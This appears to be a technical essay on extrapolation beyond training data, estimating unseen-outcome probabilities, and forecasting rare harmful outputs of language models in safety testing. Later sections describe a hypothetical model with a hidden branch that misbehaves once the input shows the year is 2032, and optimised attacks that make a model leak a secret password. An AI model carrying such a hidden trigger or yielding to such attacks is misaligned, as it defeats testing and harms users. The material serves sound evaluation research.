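The bound also doesn't guarantee low error on D just because its inputs look like those from P. The error rates of any available rule on P and D add up to at least λ. If λ is 40%, a classifier that errs on 5% of P must err on at least 35% of D, even if the two sets of photographs look identical. Measuring λ requires correct answers for D, which the developer doesn't have, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes this term as nonestimable.

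Attempts to shrink Δ can increase λ. A popular approach trains a network to produce features on which P and D look alike. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) recounts a finding that the best joint error was much higher on the features of one such network than on those of an ordinary pretrained network. This makes sense because a network can make deer and elk from two parks look alike by discarding whatever distinguishes deer from elk. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) replaces λ with a distance between the correct labelling rules of the two distributions. This distance is easier to interpret but, like λ, depends on the answers in D.

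### Fitting x² on a short interval

If the loss doesn't determine a model's answers outside the support, they must depend on the functions the architecture can represent, the optimiser that searches among them, and the assumptions the developer builds in. Suppose y = x² exactly, the training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and we want a prediction at x = 3, where the true value is 9.

A ReLU network consists of units that each compute max(0, t), where t is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. With one input and one layer of these units, the graph of the output is a chain of straight segments, and each unit adds a bend. With enough bends between −1 and 1, the chain follows the curve as closely as we like. Beyond the last bend it is a straight line. If the network continues along the tangent at x = 1, which has slope 2, it predicts

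1 + 2 × (3 − 1) = 5.

At x = 10 it predicts 19, and the truth is 100.

A prediction near 5 at x = 3 depends partly on the optimiser and the starting weights, as well as on the ReLU. The network could include a unit that computes max(0, x − 2), which is zero on every training input. Adding four times this unit to the output gives the correct 9 at x = 3, and subtracting a hundred times the unit gives −95. The training loss is the same in both cases. Gradient descent, the usual optimiser, adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. Changing this unit's weight doesn't affect the loss, so the weight stays at its random starting value. That value is usually small, which keeps the prediction near 5.

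Other models can fit the training interval just as well and give quite different answers.

| Model | What it assumes outside the data | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of narrow bumps centred on the training inputs | the output returns to zero | about 0 |
| Decision tree | the nearest training value continues | about 1 |
| Function that repeats every 2 units | the pattern repeats | 1 |
| ReLU network, idealised | the slope continues | 5 |
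| Quadratic formula | the same formula holds everywhere | 9 |

Only the last is right, because we chose a quadratic as the true curve. If the true curve had repeated instead, the quadratic would still have fit the training interval perfectly but would have been wrong outside it.

In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) ran a similar comparison on a cubic curve, with training inputs between −2 and 2. Outside that range, the predictions of a forest of decision trees stayed level. A network with 100 hidden units fitted the training data almost perfectly, but its predictions outside the range were arbitrary.

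### Straight lines beyond the data

A network's predictions outside its training data can still follow a regular pattern. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trained ReLU networks on curved functions, then fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range, along directions leading away from the origin. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation in the predictions. A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so it was already known that it must eventually become linear. The paper found that trained networks do so almost immediately outside the training range.

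Their theorem covers two-layer networks of infinite width, trained on squared loss with infinitely small steps. As an input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, the slope of the prediction approaches a constant, and the difference between the two shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this constant equals the slope at the edge of the data, so the prediction of 5 for x² is an idealisation. In experiments, the predictions of networks with other depths and widths also continued in straight lines.

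As a result, the networks failed outside the data on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They could succeed on functions that are straight along every line from the origin, such as the sum of the absolute values of the input's coordinates. Xu and colleagues proved that the network recovers a linear function if the training inputs extend in every direction around the origin. When they trained on data in which some coordinates were always positive, or one never changed, the errors on linear functions outside the data were much larger. They connect this to photographs in which camels appear only in deserts, so the training data lack some combinations of animal and background.

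Changing a network's units changes how it extrapolates. Two-layer networks whose units square their input extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer networks of the same kind did not, because repeated squaring produces polynomials of higher degree. The right architecture for extrapolation is therefore one that resembles the target function, which makes it hard to choose when that function is unknown.

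Sometimes we know part of the function a network should learn and can build that part into the architecture. For example, we can compute the shortest distance to a town by taking the shortest distance to each neighbouring town, adding the length of the road from there, and choosing the smallest total. If the architecture already takes the minimum, the network only has to learn the addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues used this idea in graph neural networks, which process points and the links between them. With suitable architectures, input features and training data, these networks predicted well on graphs whose sizes, structures and link lengths had not appeared in training.

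### Confidence far from the data

A classifier turns its class scores into probabilities by applying the softmax, so scores that change linearly with distance can make it more confident the farther an input is from the origin. Suppose that two classes have scores of 0.1t and 0 at distance t. The first class gets a probability of 73% at t = 10, 99.3% at t = 50 and 99.995% at t = 100. The probability rises because the gap between the scores grows with distance, even though nothing about the input has made that class more plausible.

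Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU classifiers become highly confident far from the data in nearly every direction. If we multiply an input by an ever larger number, it eventually enters a region where the network is linear and stays there. Each class's score then changes linearly with the multiplier, so the class with the steepest slope leads by a growing margin and its probability tends to 1, unless another class has exactly the same slope. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical weights within any such region, which is almost certainly true of an ordinarily trained network.

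They then multiplied images of random noise until the networks were 99.9% confident. A network trained on handwritten digits typically needed a factor of 1.5, and one trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 a factor of 8.1. Most of the resulting inputs were no longer valid images because their pixel values exceeded the maximum. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it applies more directly to measurements such as income or rainfall than to photographs.

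Not all classifiers behave this way. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, which add up bumps centred on the training points, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. For ReLU networks, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding a class whose probability comes to dominate those of the real classes as the input moves away from the data. This stops the network from being certain that a very distant input is a deer, but it doesn't determine how confident the network will be about an image of an unfamiliar animal that lies close to the data.

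### Drift towards a constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, reported what looks like the opposite result. As images and texts became less like the training data, their networks' predictions moved towards a fixed answer, close to the one that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier trained with log loss, that answer is the frequency of each class in the training data. For a model trained on squared error, it is the average of the training targets, which would be a third for x² between −1 and 1.

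Kang and colleagues measured how far a test set was from the training data by training a small separate model to tell the two apart. They treated the shift as larger when the two were easier to distinguish. Predictions moved towards the constant as the shift grew, across eight datasets, with image and text models and three kinds of loss. One of these losses has the network predict a variance as well as a mean. The predicted variance increased with the shift, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that the networks' outputs just get smaller.

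Kang and colleagues propose that training aligns each layer's weights with a small set of patterns that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so its signal weakens from layer to layer, and the output then depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds. When the researchers set the signal to zero in a late layer, the remaining output was close to the best constant answer. They also supported part of this explanation with a theorem about simplified networks, which shows how easily the signal can collapse.

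The theorem of Hein and colleagues is about inputs of unlimited size, while Kang and colleagues mostly changed the content of images by adding noise, rotating them or replacing photographs with sketches, and their own theorem limits the size of the input. Size matters because in a ReLU network without added constants, multiplying the input by ten multiplies every score by ten, so even a weak signal from an unfamiliar pattern becomes strong if the input is magnified enough. In the one-dimensional x² example, by contrast, an input of 3 has no unfamiliar pattern for the layers to filter out, and linear continuation is the better guide to the network's output.

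The drift is therefore the more relevant result for photographs of normal brightness, but it is often incomplete. The CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues gave the class it ranked highest an average probability of 94.9% on ordinary test photographs, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on noise. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a complete drift to the best constant prediction would have lowered the average to 10%. When Hein and colleagues searched for small changes to the noise that would raise the network's confidence, the average rose to 100%. Kang and colleagues likewise found that the drift did not occur for adversarial inputs, which are designed to mislead the network. They leave open which other properties of a shift determine whether the drift occurs and how far it goes.

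A drift to the best constant is only safe if that constant is a safe answer. Kang and colleagues tested this with a task that awards 1 point for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns an average of

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points.

One model learned to predict the points for each choice. Its best constant predictions are −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining to answer, so it declines more often as its predictions drift towards those values. A standard classifier's predictions drift towards the class frequencies. It almost never declines, because declining is never the correct label in training. The two models earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the first model's lead grew as the images shifted further from the training data.

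### Limits on slope and curvature

These studies describe what networks tend to do. Statisticians have more recently asked which assumptions would justify a prediction outside the data. Physics can supply one. Pfister and Bühlmann point out that we can measure gravity in a laboratory and use the result to calculate the energy a rocket needs. But we cannot similarly infer a drug's effect on infants from a trial on adults, because we don't fully understand the mechanism.

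When no such law is available, they propose assuming that a function is no more extreme outside the data than inside. In the simplest version, its slope stays within the range seen in the data. For the function x², with data for x between −1 and 1, the slope ranges from −2 to 2. The function equals 1 at x = 1 and can rise or fall by at most 4 between there and x = 3, so the prediction at x = 3 must lie between −3 and 5.

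The true value, 9, is outside this interval because the slope of x² reaches 6 at x = 3, which violates the assumption. If we instead limit the second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes, the upper and lower bounds both equal 9, because the second derivative of x² is 2 throughout the training interval. Both calculations use the same data between −1 and 1, and we can't tell from them which assumption will hold at 3.

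Pfister and Bühlmann also prove that, if the assumption holds, the midpoint of the interval minimises the worst-case expected squared error. With the limit on slope, the midpoint at x = 3 is 1, the same as the decision tree's prediction, while the ReLU network's prediction of 5 is at the edge of the interval. A tree that doesn't continue the trend can therefore be the more cautious choice. The width of the interval shows how much of the uncertainty comes from extrapolation. Pfister and Bühlmann suggest comparing it with the ordinary noise in the data and being wary of any single prediction when the interval is wider than the noise.

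A good fit doesn't remove the need for this. In one of their examples, straight-line regression fits two datasets about equally well, with typical errors of 0.31 and 0.30, but it extrapolates well only on the first, where the true relation is linear.

Shen and Meinshausen measure the remaining freedom by how far apart two functions can be at a distance δ from the data if they agree on all the data. For linear functions this gap is zero. For functions whose slope never exceeds L in size, it is at most 2Lδ, which in our example is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, the width of the interval from −3 to 5. If we know only that the function never decreases, the gap has no limit, because the function could rise arbitrarily steeply beyond the data.

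### Noise that reaches past the data

Random variation can sometimes supply the missing information. Suppose a pump delivers a drug at settings from 0 to 1, but the actual dose is a little above or below the setting. At a setting of 1, some patients receive 1.2, and their responses depend on the drug's effect at that dose. The response is Y = g(X + η), where X is the setting, η is the noise and g is the effect we want to learn. In the more usual model, Y = g(X) + η, the noise is in the measured response, and no observation depends on g beyond 1.

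Shen and Meinshausen consider a smooth function g that always increases or always decreases, with unbounded noise. They prove that if the noise comes before g, the full distribution of responses at settings within the data determines the distribution at every other setting. If the noise comes after g, predictions outside the data can be wrong by any amount. Fitting only the average response discards the information in the rest of the distribution, so their method, engression, fits the whole distribution.

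They tested engression on air-quality data, predicting one pollutant from another. They trained only on the lowest quarter of the input pollutant's values, using networks with three to nine layers and ten random starts for each depth. Ordinary regression networks agreed with each other inside the training range but scattered widely outside it, and the scatter grew with the number of layers. Networks with the same architecture and data differed only in their random starts and training, so the scatter is direct evidence of how little the data determined outside that range. Engression's predictions stayed accurate for some distance beyond the range before they began to diverge.

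The limit on distance is expected because a finite sample contains a limited amount of noise. If no patient received more than 1.3, the responses contain no direct information about a dose of 2. Engression also depends on where the noise enters the model, which the user must judge. When Shen and Meinshausen analysed quadratic models in which the noise came after g, engression defaulted to a linear fit. This failure is at least less erratic than that of ordinary regression.

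### Using fewer features

Limits on slope help little with the red pixel, because the problem there is which features the rule should use. Aaronson and colleagues (2026) propose a preference for sparse rules, which depend on few features. Suppose that the true rule uses at most k of n features and the learner considers only rules that also use at most k. They prove that, given enough examples, any such rule that fits the sample perfectly will probably do well under D, provided that P and D agree on the features used by either the learned rule or the true one. All other features can change in any way. Not knowing which features matter adds only modestly to the number of examples needed, which grows with k log n.

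If we treat the kind of animal as a single feature, the correct rule for cats and dogs uses only that feature. When the pixel turns yellow, the guarantee covers this rule but not the one that also uses the pixel. A learner biased towards fewer features would select the correct rule.

An old objection to this preference is that simplicity depends on the features we start with. The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the underlying puzzle in 1946 and later invented the word "grue" for things that are green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, yet we expect emeralds to stay green. "Grue" seems more complicated because its definition mentions a date, but people who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Aaronson and colleagues accept this dependence and assume that experience is already divided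 into features, such as sights and sounds. They also extend the theorem to rules that depend on a few combinations of features, which makes it rely less on one particular way of describing the data.

They tried the idea on census data, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained on people in California and tested on people in Texas, varying how many of the 711 input columns a penalty removed. The accuracies below weight the two income groups equally.

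| Columns used (average) | Withheld Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The models with more columns tended to include columns whose values differed more between the states. This is an association in one dataset and doesn't test the theorem's condition, which concerns the joint distribution of the relevant features. But it does show that models with similar scores in California could have very different scores in Texas. The models with 102 and 702 columns were about a tenth of a percentage point apart in California and more than nine points apart in Texas.

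## Estimating the probability of what has not been seen

A sample contains evidence about how often something new will turn up, though it can't determine how a model should answer outside the data. Suppose a ranger in a newly opened park records 20 sightings of seven species: eight deer, five foxes, three coyotes, and one each of badger, bobcat, marten and porcupine. We want the probability that the next sighting is of an eighth species.

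The simplest method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the probabilities that make the observed sample as likely as possible. These are the observed frequencies: 40% for deer, 25% for foxes, 15% for coyotes and 5% for each of the other four. They add up to 100%, so a new species gets a probability of zero, and the log loss is infinite if one appears.

### Laplace's rule

In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed adding one imaginary observation of every possible outcome to the real ones. If there are m possible outcomes and n observations, the probability of an outcome is

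(count + 1) / (n + m).

Suppose a field guide lists 100 species that might live in the region. Deer then get 9/120, or 7.5%, and the badger gets 2/120. Each of the 93 unseen species gets only 1/120, but together they get 93/120, or 77.5%, because the 100 imaginary observations outweigh the 20 real ones. This is hard to believe when deer alone made up 40% of the sightings.

The answer also depends heavily on how many species the field guide lists. With ten species, the unseen ones get a total probability of 3/30, or 10%, and with 1,000 they get 97%. We could add less than a whole observation for each species, but then we would have to choose how much. Adding a hundredth of an observation for each of 100 species gives the unseen ones 4.4%.

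In Laplace's own example, the sun has risen every day for 5,000 years, and the rule gives odds of about 1.8 million to one that it will rise tomorrow. Laplace added that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands what causes days and seasons. The rule suits the rare case where we know which outcomes are possible and nothing else about them.

### Good–Turing and the missing mass

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method that needs no list of species. It came from their work on the German Enigma ciphers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. The method estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of all species absent from the sample, as the share of observations whose species appears exactly once. Four of the 20 sightings are of species seen only once, so the estimate is 4/20, or 20%.

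We can see why this works by removing one of the 20 sightings and checking whether its species appears among the other 19. It does unless we remove the badger, bobcat, marten or porcupine, each seen only once. If we pick a sighting at random and pretend it came last, it therefore has a 4/20 chance of being a new species. The real next sighting relates to the 20 we have in almost the same way as the removed one relates to the other 19, so we give it the same chance. As with the temperature records, the argument requires only that the observations are exchangeable.

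We say "almost" because the argument compares each sighting with 19 others, while the next one has 20 predecessors. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017) build on this result in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* and show that, for large samples, the estimate's worst-case average squared error is about 0.61/n. For 20 sightings, this suggests a typical error of up to 18 percentage points, and putting our counts into their more detailed formula gives about 9. They also prove that the squared error of any estimator can reach at least about 0.25/n, so no other method could do very much better in the worst case.

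Good–Turing can still give absurd answers on small samples. If the counts had been 8, 5, 3, 2 and 2, no species would have occurred exactly once, and the estimate of the missing mass would be zero. If all 20 sightings had been of different species, the estimate would be 100%, leaving no probability for the species already seen. Repeated sightings of the same animal can also distort the estimate. If one badger walks past the camera three times, badgers no longer count as a species seen once, so the estimate falls even though we have learned nothing about the unseen species.

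A more basic limit is that the 20% is only a total. It may belong to a handful of fairly rare species or to hundreds of very rare ones, and the method doesn't favour a raccoon over a penguin. (The same share of items seen once appears in an explanation of why language models make false statements about rare facts.)

The seven species already seen must now share the remaining 80%. Good–Turing has a formula for this too. It replaces a count of r by

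(r + 1) · N(r + 1) / N(r),

where N(r) is the number of species seen exactly r times. No species in our sample occurs twice, so the formula replaces the badger's count of 1 by 2 × 0/4, which is zero. Practical versions avoid this by fitting a smooth curve to the values of N(r) first. With so few sightings, it is simpler to multiply every observed frequency by 0.8.

| Method | Deer | Badger | All unseen species |
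|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| Laplace, 100 possible species | 7.5% | 1.7% | 77.5% |
| Good–Turing, with seen species scaled | 32% | 4% | 20% |

### Sharing the missing mass among words

Language modelling has the same problem on a much larger scale. An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, and the wildlife station's bigram model had n = 2. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, so any training text is missing most of the reasonable ones.

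Suppose the words "startled a" occur 20 times in rangers' diaries, followed by our seven animals with the same counts as before. Discounting subtracts a small amount, say 0.75, from each count. The probability of "deer" is then 7.25/20, or 36%, and that of "badger" is 0.25/20, or 1.25%. The seven discounts leave a probability of 5.25/20, or 26%, for words that never follow "startled a" in the diaries.

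Back-off uses a shorter context to divide this 26% among the unseen words. Each word gets a share in proportion to how often it follows "a" in the diaries as a whole. If "raccoon" accounts for one in 1,000 of those cases, it gets 0.026%. The word "the" almost never follows "a", so it gets almost nothing. If a word has never followed the shorter context either, the model backs off again, to the word's overall frequency.

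A word's overall frequency can be a misleading basis for estimating the probability of an unseen word pair. "Angeles" is common in American text but nearly always follows "Los", so it is a poor guess after any other word. Kneser–Ney smoothing, one of the most successful n-gram methods, instead counts how many different words each word has followed, which gives "Angeles" a very low score however often it occurs.

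Back-off still treats "raccoon" and "lawyer" alike if they are equally common after "a". A reader of the diaries would expect "raccoon", because everything the rangers have startled so far was an animal. Some methods use evidence from similar words. If "raccoon" and "badger" both often follow "trapped a" and "photographed a", then seeing "startled a badger" should raise the probability of "startled a raccoon". Neural language models learn these similarities by representing each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways.

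The ranger can do the same with species by consulting the records of neighbouring parks and giving more of the 20% to animals that live in similar habitats. This is probably much better than dividing it equally. But if the park is on an island that raccoons never reached, this method gives raccoons too large a share.

### A million tests without a failure

When we test an AI system for dangerous failures, we often see only one kind of outcome. If a million tests all end safely, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero, because no outcome occurred exactly once. Laplace's rule with two outcomes gives a probability of 1/1,000,002 for a failure on the next test. That estimate is positive, but it depends on the imaginary failure we added.

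We can instead ask which failure rates are compatible with the result. As in the calculation for effective support, the chance that n independent tests all miss a failure of probability p is (1 − p)^n. For a million tests, this chance is 37% if p is one in a million and 5% if p is three in a million. Setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, the usual upper 95% confidence limit after n tests without a failure. For the ranger, 20 sightings without a wolverine rule out only rates above about 14% (3/n is less accurate for such a small n).

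An upper limit of three failures in a million is high for heavily used systems, because a billion uses at that rate would produce about 3,000 failures. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure, and the result would apply only to the distribution the tests were drawn from. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, therefore expect events that nobody observed during development to become prominent in deployment.

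The expected number of failures is easily confused with the probability of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. A footnote puts the probability of at least one harmful answer a day at roughly 1, but that is the average number per day. The probability is 63%, because some days have several harmful answers and 37% have none.

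### Choosing inputs that are likely to fail

To get below 3/n without more tests, we need some other source of information. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on the safety of AI systems, calls this problem low probability estimation. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define it as estimating

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1],

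where x is an input from a specified distribution, M(x) is the model's output, and C equals 1 for the outputs we want to avoid. They care about such small probabilities mainly because a distribution shift, such as users deliberately searching for harmful prompts, can make a rare failure common.

In their experiments, they replaced the catastrophe with a harmless event they could measure, which was a model giving its highest score to a particular token (a word or part of a word). They gave small language models with one, two or four layers random sequences from eight simple distributions, such as Python code or Spanish text with each token drawn independently. For each distribution, they picked 256 tokens that got the highest score between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. They knew the true rates from running about 4.3 billion inputs. The estimation methods were allowed only 65,536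 runs of the model, for which 3/n is about one in 22,000.

One family of methods uses importance sampling, which is the importance weighting described earlier, applied to samples from a distribution we choose. Suppose a model fails only on inputs that contain a certain phrase. The phrase occurs in one input in 100,000, and the model fails on a tenth of those, so the true failure rate is one in a million. We test 1,000 inputs that all contain the phrase and see about 100 failures. Each of these inputs is 100,000 times as common in our test as in reality, so we divide the 10% failure rate by 100,000 and get one in a million.

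A thousand tests are enough here because we already knew one phrase that causes failures. If a second phrase also causes failures and our test inputs never contain it, the estimate omits those failures.

Wu and Hilton's two methods search for promising inputs automatically. One raises the probability of each input token according to how much it tends to increase the target's score. The other takes a random walk through inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together. The first method, which is simpler, did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones.

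### Estimates from a network's internals

Searching for an input that produces a particular output may fail even when the output's probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but we can estimate that output's probability as 1 in 2^256 by treating the function as random. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives a more worrying example of a model that behaves well until its input convincingly shows that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write a convincing input, but the network contains the branch that checks the year.

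ARC therefore hopes to estimate the probability from the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Its main method in the 2024 experiments, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the last layer's activations on ordinary inputs and splits each input's activations into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives n² combinations from n inputs, and counts how often a combination would produce the target token.

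For example, suppose the target token appears only when two internal signals are both high, and each is high on one input in 1,000. Among 65,536 inputs, about 66 have the first signal high and about 66 the second, but there is a 94% chance that none has both. Recombining the signals across inputs gives 66 × 66 successes out of 65,536², or about one in a million. This estimate is correct if the signals are independent. If they tend to be high on the same inputs, the true rate could be far higher, and if they are never high together, it is zero.

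This assumption matters more as the number of signals grows. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical catastrophe that requires 20 features to be active at once, each with probability 1/100. The probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁴⁰ if the features are independent, but 1/100 if a single cause activates all 20.

In Wu and Hilton's experiments, both importance sampling methods, which search for inputs that produce the event, beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which uses the model's internals. Quadratic Logit Decomposition still extracted useful information from inputs on which the event never happened. It beat fitting a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, which did hardly better than always guessing the same number.

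This ranking depended partly on how the researchers scored the estimates. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, their loss was

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has infinite loss, and importance sampling often produced zeros because it found no input that led to the target token. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which someone assessing a real system wouldn't have.

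*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment, using a loss that stays finite at zero. Importance sampling frequently gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. The paper's own method reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones, much as six successive one-in-ten steps have a combined probability of one in a million. At each step, it keeps the activations closest to producing the target and randomly varies them. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered. It did best or tied for best when the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, but Quadratic Logit Decomposition did best when the loss penalised underestimates much more. For a safety test, a method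 that tends to overestimate may well be the better choice.

ARC has since had more success with simpler networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, start from a mathematical description of the input distribution and approximate how each layer changes it, without running any inputs through the network. They track averages, correlations and some measures of how far the result departs from a bell curve. With the computation needed for 5,695 samples, their method estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below one in 5,695.

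These networks were untrained, and their random weights make it reasonable to ignore most of the dependence between activations. Training, however, creates the kind of structure that could hide a branch for the year 2032. ARC conjectures that some calculation of this type can match sampling on any network if it is also given a description of the relevant structure. Nobody has yet shown how to obtain such a description for trained language models.

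### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Another approach estimates a query's probability of failure by sampling many answers to it. Language models usually choose their words at random, so the same query can get a safe answer many times and then a harmful one. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

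Measuring this by brute force takes many samples, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling on the answers. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how much less likely it was under the original. This matched the brute-force results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability was 5 × 10⁻¹², but for the riskiest of 25 rewordings it was 1.5 × 10⁻³. A brute-force test of 10,000 answers could not check the smaller figure, but a developer who tested only the original wording would underestimate the risk.

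Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to forecast the riskiest query in a deployment much larger than the test. They convert the probability p for each query to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and take the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect that these scores rise along a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line and extend it.

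Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent of the highest failure probability by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so even without having seen a harmful answer, we can forecast 10⁻⁴·⁵ for the riskiest in 10,000 and about 10⁻³·⁴, or one in 2,400, for the riskiest in 100,000.

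Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all their tests of this kind, which included much smaller samples. The average error across those tests was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so the forecasts that weren't within a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of several thousand on average.

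A harmful answer can be likely across many queries even if the riskiest single query seems unlikely to produce one, as in the example of a million queries a day. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they started from 1,000 queries.

The forecast assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but it can fail even when they do. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested it on real user prompts marked as toxic, predicting the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, a line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among another 2,050 by a factor of about 60.

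Part of the error comes from chance variation in the ten or so scores that determine the line. With the settings Jones and colleagues used, this tends to make forecasts too high, which may be why only 34% of theirs for the riskiest query were too low. The points may also follow a curve instead of a line. The most serious problem arises when a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with a model instructed to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts contained none about 87% of the time. The line was then fitted only to ordinary attacks, whose scores did not indicate how well the optimised ones would work.

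No forecaster can recover information that the test prompts don't contain, so Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model instead. They repeatedly split a large collection of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, then trained the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the test set to the deployment set. The model could have become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous, so they blocked the parts of each update that would raise a prompt's risk. On new passwords, the squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60, and the highest probability of a leak also fell. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. But the training collection had to include the rare attacks, and they tested only on new prompts of the same kinds, so there is little reason to trust the forecast for a kind of attack that nobody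 has collected yet.

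## How language models handle rare and unseen text

An n-gram model without smoothing gives probability zero to any word that never followed its context in the training text. A neural language model can't do this, because it gives each token i in its vocabulary a score z_i and then applies the softmax, which is never zero:

Pr(i | text so far) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Even a token whose score is 30 below the highest gets a positive probability, though it is less than one in 10 trillion. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every string the vocabulary can spell also has a positive probability, unless rounding makes it zero.

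Giving every string a nonzero probability removes the infinite losses but doesn't determine how much each unseen string should get. The unseen strings include both sensible new sentences and jumbles of word fragments. Because the probabilities sum to 1, any excess given to the jumbles leaves less for the sentences.

### Cutting off the tail

Suppose a model is excellent except that, at every step, it puts 1% of its probability on tokens that make no sense there. Log loss hardly penalises this, so training does little to correct it. But if we sample 100 tokens from the model, the chance that all of them make sense is 0.99^100, or 37%.

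Developers often cut off the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability reaches p. Both methods set all other probabilities to zero and scale up the rest. Suppose that after "the ranger startled a", a model gives "deer" 50%, "fox" 30%, "badger" 15%, "raccoon" 4% and "the" 1%. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps the first three. This rules out the ungrammatical "the", but also "raccoon", which is a valid continuation.

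The system that people use can therefore give some text zero probability even though the model inside it never does, and the share of text excluded this way grows with length. If the sampling rule removes 4% of the probability at each step, and the model's probabilities are correct, the system can never write 56% of genuine 20-token sentences. That may be worthwhile for someone who wants readable text, but it also means that an estimate of the risk of a rare harmful output made with one sampling rule may not hold for another. In the tests by Angell and colleagues, models gave far fewer harmful answers when they always chose the most likely word, which is top-k sampling with k = 1.

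### A language with known probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so we can't directly check whether a model gives rare sentences the right probability. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, got around this by making an artificial language. They trained a network with the medium-sized GPT-2 architecture on 1.5 million sentences from the web, then treated the strings it generates as the language to learn. This network, P, gives the exact probability of any string. For example, "So what's going to happen?" has a probability of about one in 36 million, and "to me, the fisheries are in the midst of a global financial crisis" about one in 10^18.

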